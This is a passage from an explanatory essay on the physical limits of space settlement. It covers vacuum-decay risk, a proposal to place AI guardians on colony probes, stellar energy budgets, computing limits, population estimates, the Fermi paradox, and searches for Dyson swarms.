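An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models settlement across this expanding space. If settlers travel at almost exactly light speed and their galaxies trigger 100 decay bubbles within the region they can reach, about 12% of the galaxies survive. With 1,000 bubbles, about 1% do. The survivors are near the outer edge, where the bubbles never catch up. For slower settlers, the result depends on how soon after settlement a galaxy triggers a bubble. If that takes a million years, settlers need to travel at about 99.99% of light speed to stay ahead. At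 99%, they would stay ahead only if no galaxy triggered a bubble until about 140 million years after it was settled. Otherwise, if there were many triggers, almost nothing would survive.

### Governing colonies from the start

Finnveden doubts Stone's conclusion mainly because he expects very capable AI to exist before interstellar settlement, leaving enough time to find a solution. Stone himself proposed in 2025 to ban interstellar travel until someone had designed a government with powers he described as close to God's. It would have to spread with the settlers, detect every route to a galactic disaster and stop anyone from taking it.

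In 2026 Stone proposed looking for ways to make settlements less powerful, less different from one another or less numerous. One option is to cap the resources that any group can own. But if Strumia's electron scheme worked, an energy cap wouldn't prevent vacuum decay, because the scheme takes less energy than a household uses in a week or two. Inspectors would have to look for the enormous accelerators instead. Alternatively, advanced societies might all reach the same moral conclusions and agree not to risk the galaxy. This would help a great deal, but the agreement would have to be almost perfect. If one society in a billion disagreed, a galaxy of 100 billion societies would contain 100 exceptions.

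Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI to police the colony it founds. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property and does little else. The AI would enforce three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would remain more powerful than anyone else in the system and monitor heavy industry, the building of new AIs, and how people used their computers. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman. The AI could also stop settlers from wasting resources in a race for territory and enforce contracts between distant systems.

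Ordinary law relies heavily on punishing offenders afterwards, which would work badly over astronomical distances. If one galaxy conquered another, neighbouring galaxies might not hear about it for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than send an expedition to punish the conqueror. Punishment is useless against vacuum decay because the news would arrive at almost the same time as the destruction, so a guard has to be present beforehand to prevent it.

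It would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If one system in a million attempted a galactic disaster each century, keeping the total risk at 1% over a billion years would mean missing no more than one attempt in 100 trillion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software could provide near-perfect enforcement. But proving that a program follows its specification doesn't show that the specification covers every danger physics allows. Forethought proposes sending updates when somebody discovers a new danger, but an update could take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Until it arrived, each guard would have to recognise the danger itself.

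Identical guards would share any flaw, as identical AI judges would, but using several designs also has a drawback. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every system has a faulty guard. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the systems, and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to almost 10%. Using several designs would therefore limit the harm if a faulty guard became a tyrant, but it would make vacuum decay more likely, because one unguarded system is enough to cause it.

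Forethought admits that the plan would lock in a code of law. A code that was too strict or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but rogue groups could get round one that was easy to change. Monitoring would also have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, and some people would consider that a serious loss of freedom or privacy even if the guard never misused it.

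Forethought suggests delaying launches while people choose the rules, and switching the guards off once everyone has settled the reachable stars and the expansion of space has isolated groups of galaxies from one another. A disaster in one group could not then reach the others, though a society could still create great suffering within its own region. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if engineers could not guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code. No one can give such a guarantee for any advanced AI system today.

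## How long it could last and how many minds it could hold

A civilisation that escaped these dangers could still last only as long as it had usable energy. The Sun will burn steadily for about another five billion years. Smaller stars last far longer because they burn their fuel so slowly. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, give a star's approximate lifetime as

*t* = 10¹⁰ years / *m*ᵃ

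where *m* is the star's mass compared with the Sun's, and *a* is between 3 and 4. A star of half the Sun's mass would last 80 to 160 billion years. The smallest red dwarfs, the dim, cool stars that make up most of the galaxy's total, last about 10 trillion.

Adams and Laughlin expect ordinary star formation in a galaxy like ours to end between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now. At the present rate, the gas would run out within 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate falls as gas becomes scarce, and dying stars return some of their gas. The galaxy will still be bright for much of that time, because red dwarfs grow brighter as they age. A trillion years from now, it should shine with the light of about 10 billion Suns, which is about as bright as a typical galaxy today.

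| Energy source | When it ends, in years from now |
|---|---|
| The Sun's steady burning | 5 billion |
| The smallest red dwarfs shining today | about 10 trillion |
| Ordinary star formation | 1 trillion to 100 trillion |
| New stars from collisions between brown dwarfs (objects too small to shine as stars) | about 10²³ |
| Decay of ordinary matter, if protons decay | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ |
| Radiation from the largest black holes | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

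The later energy sources are extremely weak. If protons last 10³⁷ years on average, their decay in a dead star of the Sun's mass would release less than 600 watts, enough to run about 30 human brains.

A long-lived star doesn't provide more energy in total. A red dwarf with a tenth of the Sun's mass lives a thousand times as long but gives out about a tenth as much energy over its life. Settlers there could keep only a small population going for trillions of years.

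Collecting starlight is also a wasteful way to use a star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. Matter spiralling into a black hole can release between 6% and 42% of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole spins. Nobody knows how to build the equipment, but a civilisation that could feed dead stars to black holes would get roughly 80 to 600 times as much energy from them as they gave out as starlight.

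### The least energy a thought can cost

The number of thoughts this energy could power depends on the temperature of the computer. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder must then increase somewhere else, so the computer has to give off heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is the Landauer limit mentioned earlier, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 27 °C. Halving the absolute temperature halves this minimum.

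Present chips use far more energy than this limit requires. Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Each operation uses as much energy as erasing 240 million bits at the limit. A single operation involves many bits, so engineers could not close the whole gap without changing how computers work.

Reversible computing could avoid most erasures. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a reversible computer would still have to erase bits to correct errors and to clear space for new memories.

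A computer also has to get rid of its heat. Suppose a swarm captures all the Sun's light and radiates the waste heat from its outer side. It would settle at about 120 °C at the Earth's distance from the Sun and about −200 °C at Neptune's, where each joule could power 5.5 times as many erasures. However, the outer swarm would need 900 times the area, so saving energy this way would take much more material.

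### Whether thinking could go on for ever

In 1979 Freeman Dyson, who had proposed the swarm, asked whether a finite store of energy could support an endless amount of thought. The universe cools as it expands, so he imagined creatures that cooled with it. In his model, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses energy at a quarter of the rate, so each thought takes half as much energy.

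At half the temperature, the creature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much, so it would eventually overheat. Dyson proposed that it hibernate, thinking only part of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it slept.

Freese and Kinney set out the mathematics in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. If a creature's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, where *t* is the age of the universe, its total thought is proportional to the integral of *t*⁻²ᵖ, which grows without limit if *p* is at most 1/2. The total energy it uses is proportional to the integral of *t*⁻³ᵖ, which stays finite if *p* is greater than 1/3. Any *p* above 1/3 and no greater than 1/2 therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. Dyson chose 3/8, at which each doubling of the creature's total experience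 takes 16 times as long as the one before. On his figures, a society as complex as humanity could live for ever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in less than five hours.

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down, but in 1998 astronomers found that it was speeding up. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that this acceleration makes his scheme unworkable. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, space will always contain a faint radiation that stops its temperature from falling below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Every thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of thoughts.

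They also raise objections that would apply in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually break with nobody awake to mend it. A society with limited matter also has limited memory, so it has to keep erasing old memories or stop having new thoughts. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but maintained that analogue computers could overcome their other objections to his core argument.

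Freese and Kinney reply that the minimum temperature is permanent only if the energy driving the acceleration is exactly constant. If that energy thins out over time, the minimum can fall quickly enough for Dyson's scheme to work. The DESI galaxy survey reported hints of this in 2024 and 2025, but not a firm detection. Freese and Kinney agree that memory would stay finite, so life might continue for ever while each individual eventually forgot its past.

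The dispute hardly matters for a civilisation meant to last billions of years, because Krauss and Starkman put the limits they describe beyond 10⁵⁰ years.

### Whether a civilisation should wait for the cold

If computing takes less energy as the universe cools, a civilisation might gather resources now and use them later. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. One joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The civilisation would lose little by waiting, because stars lose only a small share of their mass as light.

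The full gain is out of reach, because a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues' more realistic example is a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running at a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Its gain would be a factor of about 270 million. It would use only about as much power as a large power station, and would take more than 10⁴⁴ years to spend its energy. If protons decayed after 10³³ years, it would have to spend faster and run hotter, and the gain would fall to about 360,000. (They give 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but their inputs yield about 10⁹⁰.)

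Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the argument, which assumes that a computer can put its disorder only into the background radiation of space. Today's universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium and can also absorb disorder. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and push the resulting disorder into the cold body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on the two bodies and not on how cold space is, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

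Waiting starts to pay only when a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues then give the number of bits it can erase by letting that matter cool to the temperature of space as

*N* = (*C*/*k* ln 2) × (*R* − 1 − ln *R*)

where *k* is again Boltzmann's constant, *C* is the heat capacity of the matter and *R* is its temperature divided by that of space. If *R* rises from 10 to 100 while the civilisation waits, it can erase 14 times as many bits. Even then, it could first trap some of the background radiation in containers and use that as another cold body.

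The correction seems decisive against sleeping through the present era, but some early uses of energy would still be wasteful. A swarm that radiates its waste heat into space loses that heat for good, so a very patient civilisation would avoid building one. It would have good reason to take control of matter early and stop stars from wasting it.

### Minds around one star

A less patient civilisation could support an enormous population on starlight alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm could supply computers around the Sun with 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. At 10¹² operations per joule, a little below the H100's efficiency, they would perform 1.3 × 10³⁸ operations per second.

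If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's best guess for what the brain does, it would use a kilowatt and the star would support 1.3 × 10²³ minds, about 16 trillion times the number of people alive today. If it needs 10¹⁸, the earlier figure for emulating a brain's firing neurons, it would use a megawatt and the population would be a thousand times smaller.

| Computer | Operations per joule | Minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second | Minds at 10¹⁸ operations per second |
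|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| At the Landauer limit at 27 °C, erasing 1,000 bits per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| At the Landauer limit at 27 °C, erasing one bit per operation | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |

The brain's power use provides a check that doesn't depend on counting operations. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so equally efficient hardware would support about 6 × 10²⁴ minds around one star.

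Material could run out before energy does. By the earlier estimate, a human-sized emulation needs at least 4,500 of today's chips to hold it in memory. If each chip weighed a kilogram with its cooling and power supply, 1.3 × 10²³ minds would need about 100 times the mass of the Earth. The Sun's four rocky planets together have only twice the Earth's mass, enough for about 2.6 × 10²¹ minds. The populations estimated from energy are therefore possible only with denser memory, which would remove this limit. A memory card already stores far more per gram than an AI chip does.

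Most of the galaxy's 250 billion stars are much dimmer than the Sun, and Adams and Laughlin put their combined light at that of 10 billion Suns. If all that light powered today's chips, they would support about 10³³ minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

### Why published estimates differ so much

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer digital lives. For biological people, he assumed 10 billion per star, which makes the loss 10²³ lives per century.

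In a 2014 book, Bostrom estimated how many lives could ever exist in the reachable universe. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives Bostrom's results as at least 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The biological total corresponds to settling one in ten of some 10²⁰ stars, with a billion people at each for a billion years. The digital total corresponds to room-temperature computers running at the Landauer limit around all of those stars for about 30 billion years.

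Newberry estimates about 100 trillion lives on Earth, assuming eleven billion per century for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. For the solar system, he multiplies the Earth's population by two billion, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. For digital people, he assigns 1% of the Sun's output and allows about 20 watts each.

| Estimate | What it counts | People per star | Starlight per person, in watts | Total |
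|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, biological | Lives per century, Virgo Supercluster | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 10²³ |
| Bostrom 2003, digital | Lives per century, Virgo Supercluster | 10²⁵ | 40 | 10³⁸ |
| Bostrom 2014, biological | All future lives, reachable universe | 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | All future lives, reachable universe | 10²⁹ | 0.004 | 10⁵⁸ |
| Newberry, biological | All future lives, Milky Way | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 10³⁵ |
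| Newberry, digital | All future lives, Milky Way | 2 × 10²³ | 2,000 | 10⁴⁵ |

Bostrom's two 2014 totals differ by 23 powers of ten, and 20 of those come from the amount of starlight allotted to each person. His biological settlers live on planets and let nearly all their star's light escape into space, while his digital people would each use a tiny fraction of the power of a brain. The other three powers of ten come from the share of stars in use and the length of time.

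Newberry's biological total for the galaxy contains an arithmetic mistake. He says he multiplies the solar system's 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the number of stars, at least 100 billion, and gets 10²⁵. The correct product is 2 × 10³⁰, which would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁰. There might not be enough material to support that many people. The solar system's rocky planets would provide about 600 tonnes for each of its 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Shielding as heavy as the Earth's atmosphere takes 10 tonnes per square metre, so each person could have a shielded area of at most 60 square metres, with nothing left for soil, water or machines.

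These totals describe what could exist. Newberry also weights his scenarios by how likely they are, which gives an expected total of around 10³⁰ future lives. For a sceptic who sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further, he reports 10²⁸ lives. Multiplying his published inputs gives closer to 10²³. That is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, but errors this large are a reason to treat any single figure with caution.

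### Why growth has to stop

A civilisation could reach these limits surprisingly soon. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at 2.3% growth a year that would grow tenfold roughly every century.

| Energy use equals | Years from now at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 380 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,350 |
| The galaxy's output, at 10 billion Suns | 2,400 |
| The galaxy's output, if all 250 billion stars were as bright as the Sun | 2,500 |

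Nobody could collect the galaxy's energy by then, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Heat is the problem in the first row, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. They would have to move industry off the planet or stop growing long before they used as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

The speed of light stops such growth even sooner than the table suggests. A civilisation expanding at light speed in every direction reaches a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out, so after *t* years that volume grows by a fraction of 3/*t* a year. This rate falls below 2.3% after 130 years. Once the settled region is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, the rate drops to about 2/*t*. After 10,000 years, energy use could grow by no more than about 0.02% a year, and slower ships or long stops to build factories would reduce that further.

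More efficient computers would postpone the limit for thinking, but not by much. A computer that used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit per operation at room temperature would do 350 million times as much computing per joule as today's chips. Growth of 2.3% a year would use up that improvement in under 900 years. Reversible computing could let growth continue for longer, but error correction and the supply of matter would eventually stop it.

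Economic growth doesn't have to match growth in energy use, because people can come to value things that take little energy to make. But for growth to continue for ever, the value people get from each joule would have to rise without limit.

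## What the empty galaxy says about feasibility

Another civilisation would have had ample time to fill the galaxy before us. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that travellers at a steady 10% of light speed could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They also cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the region best suited to complex life are older than the Sun. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where are they?" in 1950, and still nobody has found a sign of another civilisation.

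If settling the galaxy is feasible and civilisations arise often, settlers should already be here. We see no sign of them, so at least one of those assumptions is probably false. Hart and Tipler accepted that settlement is feasible and concluded that civilisations rarely arise. A sceptic about space settlement can instead accept that civilisations arise often and conclude that something always prevents them from expanding.

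### Where the filter is

In the 1990s Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation that fills its galaxy. The filter could be a single step or several. Life might hardly ever begin or get beyond single cells. Civilisations might destroy themselves or be unable to reach other stars.

Humanity has already passed some of these steps. If the filter is behind us, we were extraordinarily lucky, but the silence is no reason to expect failure from now on. If it is ahead, most civilisations that reach our stage get no further, and we should expect the same. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this difference important for policy because a late filter would strengthen the case for spending more on preventing existential risks.

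A filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. If one star in a billion produces a civilisation like ours, the galaxy's 250 billion stars would have produced about 250. Even if each had a 99% chance of failing to fill the galaxy, there would be only an 8% chance that all 250 failed. For even odds that all of them failed, each one's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 360.

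Bostrom concluded from this in 2008 that finding simple life on Mars would be bad news if it had begun independently, and that finding fossils of complex animals there would be worse. Life would have started twice in one solar system, so its origin could hardly be the filter, and more of the improbability would have to come later. The filter could still be behind us, for example in the evolution of complex cells, but the discovery would make a filter ahead of us more likely.

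### How far silence should lower confidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *f* be the chance, before considering the silence, that galaxy-wide expansion is feasible. Let *e* be the chance that another civilisation arose early enough to have completed it, and *v* the chance that such a civilisation would have expanded in a way we would have noticed. If these are independent, the chance that expansion is feasible, given the silence, is

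*f*(1 − *ev*) / (1 − *fev*)

If there is a 1/2 chance that expansion is feasible and, independently, a 1/2 chance that others arose early enough, then out of 100 equally likely cases, expansion is feasible in 50, and others arose early enough in 25 of those. If we would certainly have noticed them, the silence rules out these 25 cases. Expansion is feasible in 25 of the remaining 75, so the probability that it is feasible falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

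The silence rules out only five cases in 100 for someone who starts out 90% sure that we are alone. Expansion is feasible in 45 of the remaining 95, a probability of about 0.47.

| Chance that others arose early enough | Chance that we would have noticed their expansion | Feasibility after the silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 10% | 100% | 47% |
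| 10% | 50% | 49% |

The starting odds on feasibility matter too. Suppose a reader finds the engineering arguments convincing and starts out 90% confident that such a civilisation is feasible. If they give even odds that early civilisations arose, the silence would lower their confidence only to 82%. The silence is therefore strong evidence against feasibility only for people who are confident that others arose.

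### How likely it is that we are alone

That confidence usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. The factors are the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets per planetary system, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Authors commonly use a single best guess for each.

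Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle arises from using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is less than 10⁻⁴³. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

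They then did this with the real equation, in two versions. The first recombined guesses from the published literature at random. The second used their own ranges, and its least certain factor by far was how readily life begins. They gave that rate a median of one origin of life per suitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. In the second version, the number of civilisations has a median of 0.32 but a mean of 27 million, because a few possible outcomes have a very large number of civilisations.

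| Basis | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, and nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| Own ranges, and no galaxy-wide energy use in a large survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Own ranges, and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row can't be used to defend feasibility, because it assumes that settling the galaxy is possible and that civilisations do it when they can. The row to use is the 52% from before the silence is counted, but it needs adjusting because the Drake equation counts civilisations that exist at the same time, whereas Hart's argument concerns any that ever existed. Adding up the paper's inputs over 10 billion years gives about a 44% chance that no detectable civilisation ever arose here. If we start with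 a 50% probability of feasibility and assume we would certainly notice expansion, the silence lowers that probability to about 31%.

This result depends heavily on the standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" supports so wide a range partly with a thought experiment about proteins. A protein that had to find its folded shape by random search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, but real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected chains that do. The paper argues that before evolution began, some other process would have had to guide the chemistry, and nobody knows whether one exists. A chemist who thought one probably did could reasonably choose a narrower range. With a standard deviation of five powers of ten and everything else unchanged, the chance that we are alone falls from 52% to about 30% for the galaxy, and from 38% to under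 1% for the observable universe. The chance that no other civilisation ever arose in our galaxy falls to about 7%, and the silence would then lower the probability that a galaxy-wide civilisation is feasible from 50% to about 7%.

So the case for feasibility leans on an unsolved problem in chemistry. Evidence that life starts easily would be bad news for it.

Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us. Accounting for the lack of settlers cuts their median for the share of planets with life by a factor of about 10³⁷, but hardly changes their median for how long civilisations last. Their inputs partly determine this result. They allow life to be extremely rare, but assume that at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable and stay so for at least a century. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps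 covered less than seven powers of ten, or if the chance of becoming detectable were radically uncertain. They also treat the factors as independent, although disasters such as gamma-ray bursts could affect many planets at once. The effect was modest in the two such cases they tested.

### Silence from other galaxies

If probes can cross between galaxies, someone could have reached us from many more places. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that there are millions of galaxies from which probes could have arrived by now. As a rough calculation, probes that left a billion years ago at half the speed of light could have covered 500 million light years, and a sphere of that radius contains some 150,000 galaxies. Allowing three billion years raises the number to about four million, even ignoring the expansion of space.

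This makes it harder to argue that aliens are common and we happen to live in an empty galaxy. It is much weaker evidence against the view that life is extremely rare. With the wide range of Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that nobody arose falls only from 44% for one galaxy to about 39% for a few million. With the narrower range, it falls from 7% to well under 1%.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model assumes that evolution must pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the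 time a planet stays habitable makes completing them all 64 times as likely.

The number of hard steps can be estimated from the Earth's history. On planets that complete them all, the steps are on average evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left over at the end is about as long as each gap. The Earth should be habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, out of 5.4 billion in total, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. The paper uses six as its middle estimate and treats 3 to 12 as plausible.

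In the grabby civilisations model, the rate at which such civilisations appear is set by treating our own date as typical of when one might begin, and their speed is inferred from the fact that we see none. A fast civilisation is hard to see before it arrives. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 90% of light speed, its probes would arrive only about 110 million years after its first light. At 10% of light speed, they would arrive nine billion years after it. Slow grabby civilisations should therefore be visible in our sky, while most places would either have seen no sign of a fast one or already have been taken by it.

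On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we would meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now. The model shows that a sky that looks empty from here is consistent with expansion being feasible and others already doing it. It is not evidence that expansion is feasible, because it assumes so.

In the grabby aliens model, suppose that ordinary civilisations last a million years and that some of them turn grabby. We can then expect our galaxy to have ever had even one other ordinary civilisation only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 turn grabby. If our galaxy has had many civilisations like ours, the model therefore gives us very poor odds of expanding.

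In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues disputed the existence of hard steps, arguing that complex life and intelligence may have appeared when they did because the Earth's environment, especially its oxygen level, did not allow them earlier. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first lineage may have crowded out later ones. If they are right, Hanson's estimates of timing lose their basis. But easier steps would also mean more civilisations, which would make the silence stronger evidence that something stops them from expanding.

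Kipping's June 2026 model avoids the dispute by leaving evolution out. It has three inputs: how often a process that spreads without limit starts in a galaxy, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date it could start. This can be any process, with or without probes, that prevents observers like us from arising in the places it reaches.

The equation gives the share of galaxies still untouched as *e*^(−*X*), where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *X* is the average number of launches that could have reached a given galaxy by now. Kipping calculates *X* by adding the expected launches within that galaxy to those from every other galaxy close enough for probes to have arrived, given their speed, their launch date and the expansion of space. The contribution from other galaxies grows with the cube of the speed, because faster probes can arrive from a larger volume. Half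 of all galaxies have been reached when *X* is 0.69, and 99.9% when it is 6.9.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Earliest launch, in years after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 billion | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% | 4.5 billion | One per million galaxies |
| Almost 100% | 4.5 billion | One per billion galaxies |

The later starting date allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, as some are known to have done, and then as long as humans took to evolve after the Earth formed. The earlier date assumes that some planets formed sooner or evolved life faster.

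We could live in an untouched half of the universe, but the untouched share falls quickly as launches increase. In the middle row, ten times as many launches would leave one galaxy in 1,000 untouched. A hundred times as many, or one per 10,000 galaxies, would leave about one in 10³⁰. Our existence alone can't show which case is real, because observers like us would always find themselves in an untouched place.

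The thresholds limit how often aggressive expansion begins, which depends on how often civilisations arise, whether they can cross between galaxies, and whether any of them wants to. A universe full of civilisations that stop at the edge of their own galaxies would pass Kipping's test.

### Searches for waste heat

Astronomers can also look for settled stars directly. A Dyson swarm should make its star look dimmer in visible light and, because of the swarm's waste heat, brighter in infrared. But dust around a star has much the same effect.

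Early searches used a catalogue of about 250,000 infrared sources and found no strong candidates. In 2022 a team led by Matías Suazo analysed more than 100 million stars and set upper limits on how many could have partial swarms. The limit for the easiest kind to detect was about one star in 100,000.

The same project then looked for individual candidates. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) began with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. The team kept the 320,000 that the WISE space telescope had detected at both of its longest wavelengths, and compared each with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by a swarm. About 11,000 matched a model reasonably well. The team then removed stars in dusty nebulae, stars with other signs of a natural cause, weak detections and blended images. The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, are all red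 dwarfs.

WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of it. Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable, steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) used sharper radio images to show that the source near G is such a galaxy, and found no radio emission from the star.

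The best test came from the James Webb Space Telescope, which sees far finer detail. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) used it to observe D and E, two of the candidates without radio sources. Each star has a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky (roughly the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres), and these galaxies produce the extra infrared.

| Candidate | State of the evidence in 2026 |
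|---|---|
| A | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B | Strong evidence of a background source |
| C | Strong evidence of a background source |
| D | Webb found a background galaxy |
| E | Webb found a background galaxy |
| F | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy close to the line of sight |

The verdicts on A, B, C and F come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), which compared the positions of the stars with those of the infrared sources. That study found no obvious contamination near D, where Webb then found a galaxy, so F may be contaminated too, even though the evidence for it is weak. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the seven stars and three similar ones look like ordinary red dwarfs, but still could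 not clearly explain the infrared from those that Webb had not observed.

*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) describes another case, with excess infrared light that persists through every check of the data and that a known neighbouring object cannot explain. WISE cannot separate the star from a source almost exactly behind it, and warm dust remains a plausible explanation. After what happened to D and E, a background galaxy is the obvious explanation to rule out first.

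These searches are evidence that no civilisation has built large, warm swarms around a large share of the galaxy's stars. If one star in 100,000 near us had such a swarm, the 2024 sample should have contained about 50. Even if all seven candidates had been real, that would be only one star in 700,000, assuming that the filters did not throw out many genuine swarms.

The search could have missed smaller or colder swarms. Its models covered swarms that intercept at least 10% of their star's light, at temperatures from −173 to 427 °C. It would probably have missed a swarm that intercepted only 1%. It would also have missed a swarm as far from a Sun-like star as Neptune is from the Sun, because the swarm would be too cold.

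Searching whole galaxies is a cruder but much wider test. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation could be using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few in which one could be using more than half. A galaxy where a civilisation used 10% would not stand out. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) mentions an extreme way to hide, proposed by the astronomer Brian Lacki, which is to enclose an entire galaxy in a screen that radiates at barely above the temperature of empty space.

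### Hidden, quiet or absent by choice

The galaxy may only seem empty. Vidal and colleagues call Hart and Tipler's argument flawed because people have barely searched for alien probes or traces of past visits, even in the solar system. This is a fair objection when it comes to visits, since erosion and crustal movement would probably destroy any artefact on Earth more than about four million years old, and a dead probe on a small asteroid could easily have escaped notice. The objection is weaker against settlers who stayed and kept building, because a self-copying industry that had worked through the asteroid belt for a billion years would be hard to miss.

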